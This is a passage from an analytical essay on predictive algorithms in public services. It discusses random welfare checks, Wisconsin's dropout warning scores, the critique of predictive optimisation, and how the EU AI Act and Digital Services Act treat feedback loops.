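She and colleagues argue that the model of people's reactions need not be perfect, because the aim is to find out which factors matter. This is reasonable if the agency uses the results to decide what to monitor after launch, but less so if it uses them to declare a system safe. The ranking depends on the range the user enters for each factor, so a factor given too narrow a range will look unimportant. A simulation also cannot show the effects of reactions its makers left out, such as deterrence in the Baltimore study.

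### The ethics of drawing lots

A random check can send an official to the home of someone who has given no cause for suspicion. In the example, 79% of the people chosen at random would have done nothing wrong, but so would 68% of those chosen by the score. Random selection also spreads the burden evenly, giving each recipient about a 1 in 600 chance of being checked each year. The stronger objection is to what happens during the check. An office that wants to learn from random cases should begin with records it already holds, avoid unannounced home visits, and make sure nobody loses money because of a late form.

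Checking only people who consent would skew the results, because they will differ from those who refuse. The office can instead announce publicly that it selects some people at random, and tell each of them that they were chosen this way but not tell the investigator why.

Withholding a benefit that people have a legal right to is hard to justify, even when it would allow a useful comparison with those who receive it. Lotteries are easier to defend when there is too little money for everyone who qualifies, or when nobody knows whether a new form of help works. Suppose a programme has 1,000 places and its score cannot reliably separate the applicants ranked 901st to 1,100th. It could guarantee places to the first 900 and draw lots among the other 200 for the last 100 places. Agencies can also randomise when help begins, or randomise reminders and outreach without changing who is entitled to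 help.

Deploying a system without a trial is also an experiment on the public, possibly without anyone learning from it. That does not justify a trial that leaves people without food or money for rent.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An agency might ask whether it needs a prediction before measuring the prediction's side effects. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils scored in eighth grade. The system ranked them fairly well. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

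To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils on either side of the system's cut-offs. A pupil got the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. Pupils just above and just below that line are almost alike, so the label is close to random among them. In districts that used the system, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6.

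This result is inconclusive, though it is often summarised as a weak or null effect. A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison also covers only pupils near the cut-off. Randomised trials elsewhere give little reason for optimism, though they were short. One assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt a warning system and, after a year, found a small fall in chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

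The scores also had an unwelcome side effect. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was around 35% for White pupils and around 60% for non-White pupils. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

Perdomo and colleagues then built a second model that used only school and district data. They compared the 11% of pupils whom each model rated most at risk. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen with school and district data. The researchers argue that help that raised each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in either group, so the individual scores add nothing useful.

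That conclusion depends on how the help works. Each group contains about 4,400 of the 40,000 pupils in the test data. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, it produces 220 extra graduates in either group. But if it works for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, the results differ. The group chosen by individual scores contains about 1,716 such pupils and the group chosen by school-level data about 1,408, so there would be roughly 215 extra graduates in the first and 176 in the second. The study did not measure which assumption is closer to the truth.

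Targeting schools also requires less personal data than scoring individual pupils, and it can direct money to smaller classes or better buildings, which individual scores cannot do. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "a much more actionable way" to improve graduation. The drawback is that struggling pupils in successful districts get lower priority. The approach works in Wisconsin because the state is so segregated that five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The researchers warn against assuming the same of places like New York City.

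The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 and told districts it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024) that predictive optimisation tends not to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. By predictive optimisation they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction, as when a judge uses a reoffending score to decide on release.

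Wang and her co-authors argue that officials can predict an outcome well without knowing what would help, that the recorded outcome often differs from the one that matters, and that the people being scored may adapt to the score or differ from those in the training data. They think redesign rarely removes these problems, so developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone deploys it.

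The evidence from welfare and policing supports several of these objections, but organisations still have to make decisions, and the alternatives have side effects too. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model, which is usually a mix of fixed categories and staff discretion. They cite research on American housing vouchers, where the priority categories combined old ideas about the deserving poor with local ties and health needs, and were not tied to any clearly stated housing outcome. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and Colombia's simple eligibility formula was easy to manipulate.

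Replacing discretion can also do good. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted risk assessments in 2017, though they caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the wider reforms that often accompany them. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The trial shows that prediction combined with substantial help can work, but not that the prediction was necessary, because advisers might have achieved the same with students chosen by a simple rule, such as a failed course. Testing this would require a third group of students, chosen by the rule and given the same advice.

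It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers when a mistake deprives someone of their liberty or income, as long as the rule or official that the score would replace is held to the same standard.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a provision written specifically for feedback loops, but it does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, partly because the technical standards were late. In December 2026 the timetable is:

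| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on some individual crime prediction (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as policing, education and public benefits, including Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | 2 August 2030 |

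Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits the sale or use of AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban. The guidelines exclude forecasts about places from the ban, so software like PredPol remains legal. They also exclude predictions of administrative offences, which may cover much benefit fraud, and tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. The word "solely" is open to interpretation, though under the guidelines any additional factor must be real and substantial. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced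 enforcement.

Under Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that this clause does not mention models trained once on a fixed dataset. Those models can also change the population they score, but only the article's general requirement for accuracy and consistent performance applies to them. It is unclear whether the clause would cover a model like Rotterdam's, which the city retrained once a year.

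Consistent performance is a poor test for a feedback loop, because a self-fulfilling score can be equally accurate every year. Article 15's clause also does not address displacement, which may never appear in the system's data. PredPol re-estimated its model every day, so it would fit the clause's description of a learning system well. But the Act's list of high-risk police tools concerns assessments of people, so it probably does not cover forecasts of places.

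The Act may also not cover simple formulas. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and Nolte and colleagues treat rules written entirely by humans as unable to do this. On that reading, a scheme like Robodebt would not count as AI.

The July amendment allows agencies and companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. This should make audits like Amsterdam's easier, but the amendment explicitly creates no obligation to carry them out.

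The main law for recommender systems is the Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and mental health. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent annual audit. Under the European Union amendment, these assessments are the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

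These duties are broad enough to cover all three recommender loops, but they do not specify how to measure them. A platform can assess its effect on public debate without running a holdout, and an auditor can confirm that the assessment took place without learning how the feed affected users. Smaller platforms do not have these duties. The Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, which could help them study slow changes in what people see. But if a platform has always applied its ranking to every user, its data will contain no comparison group.
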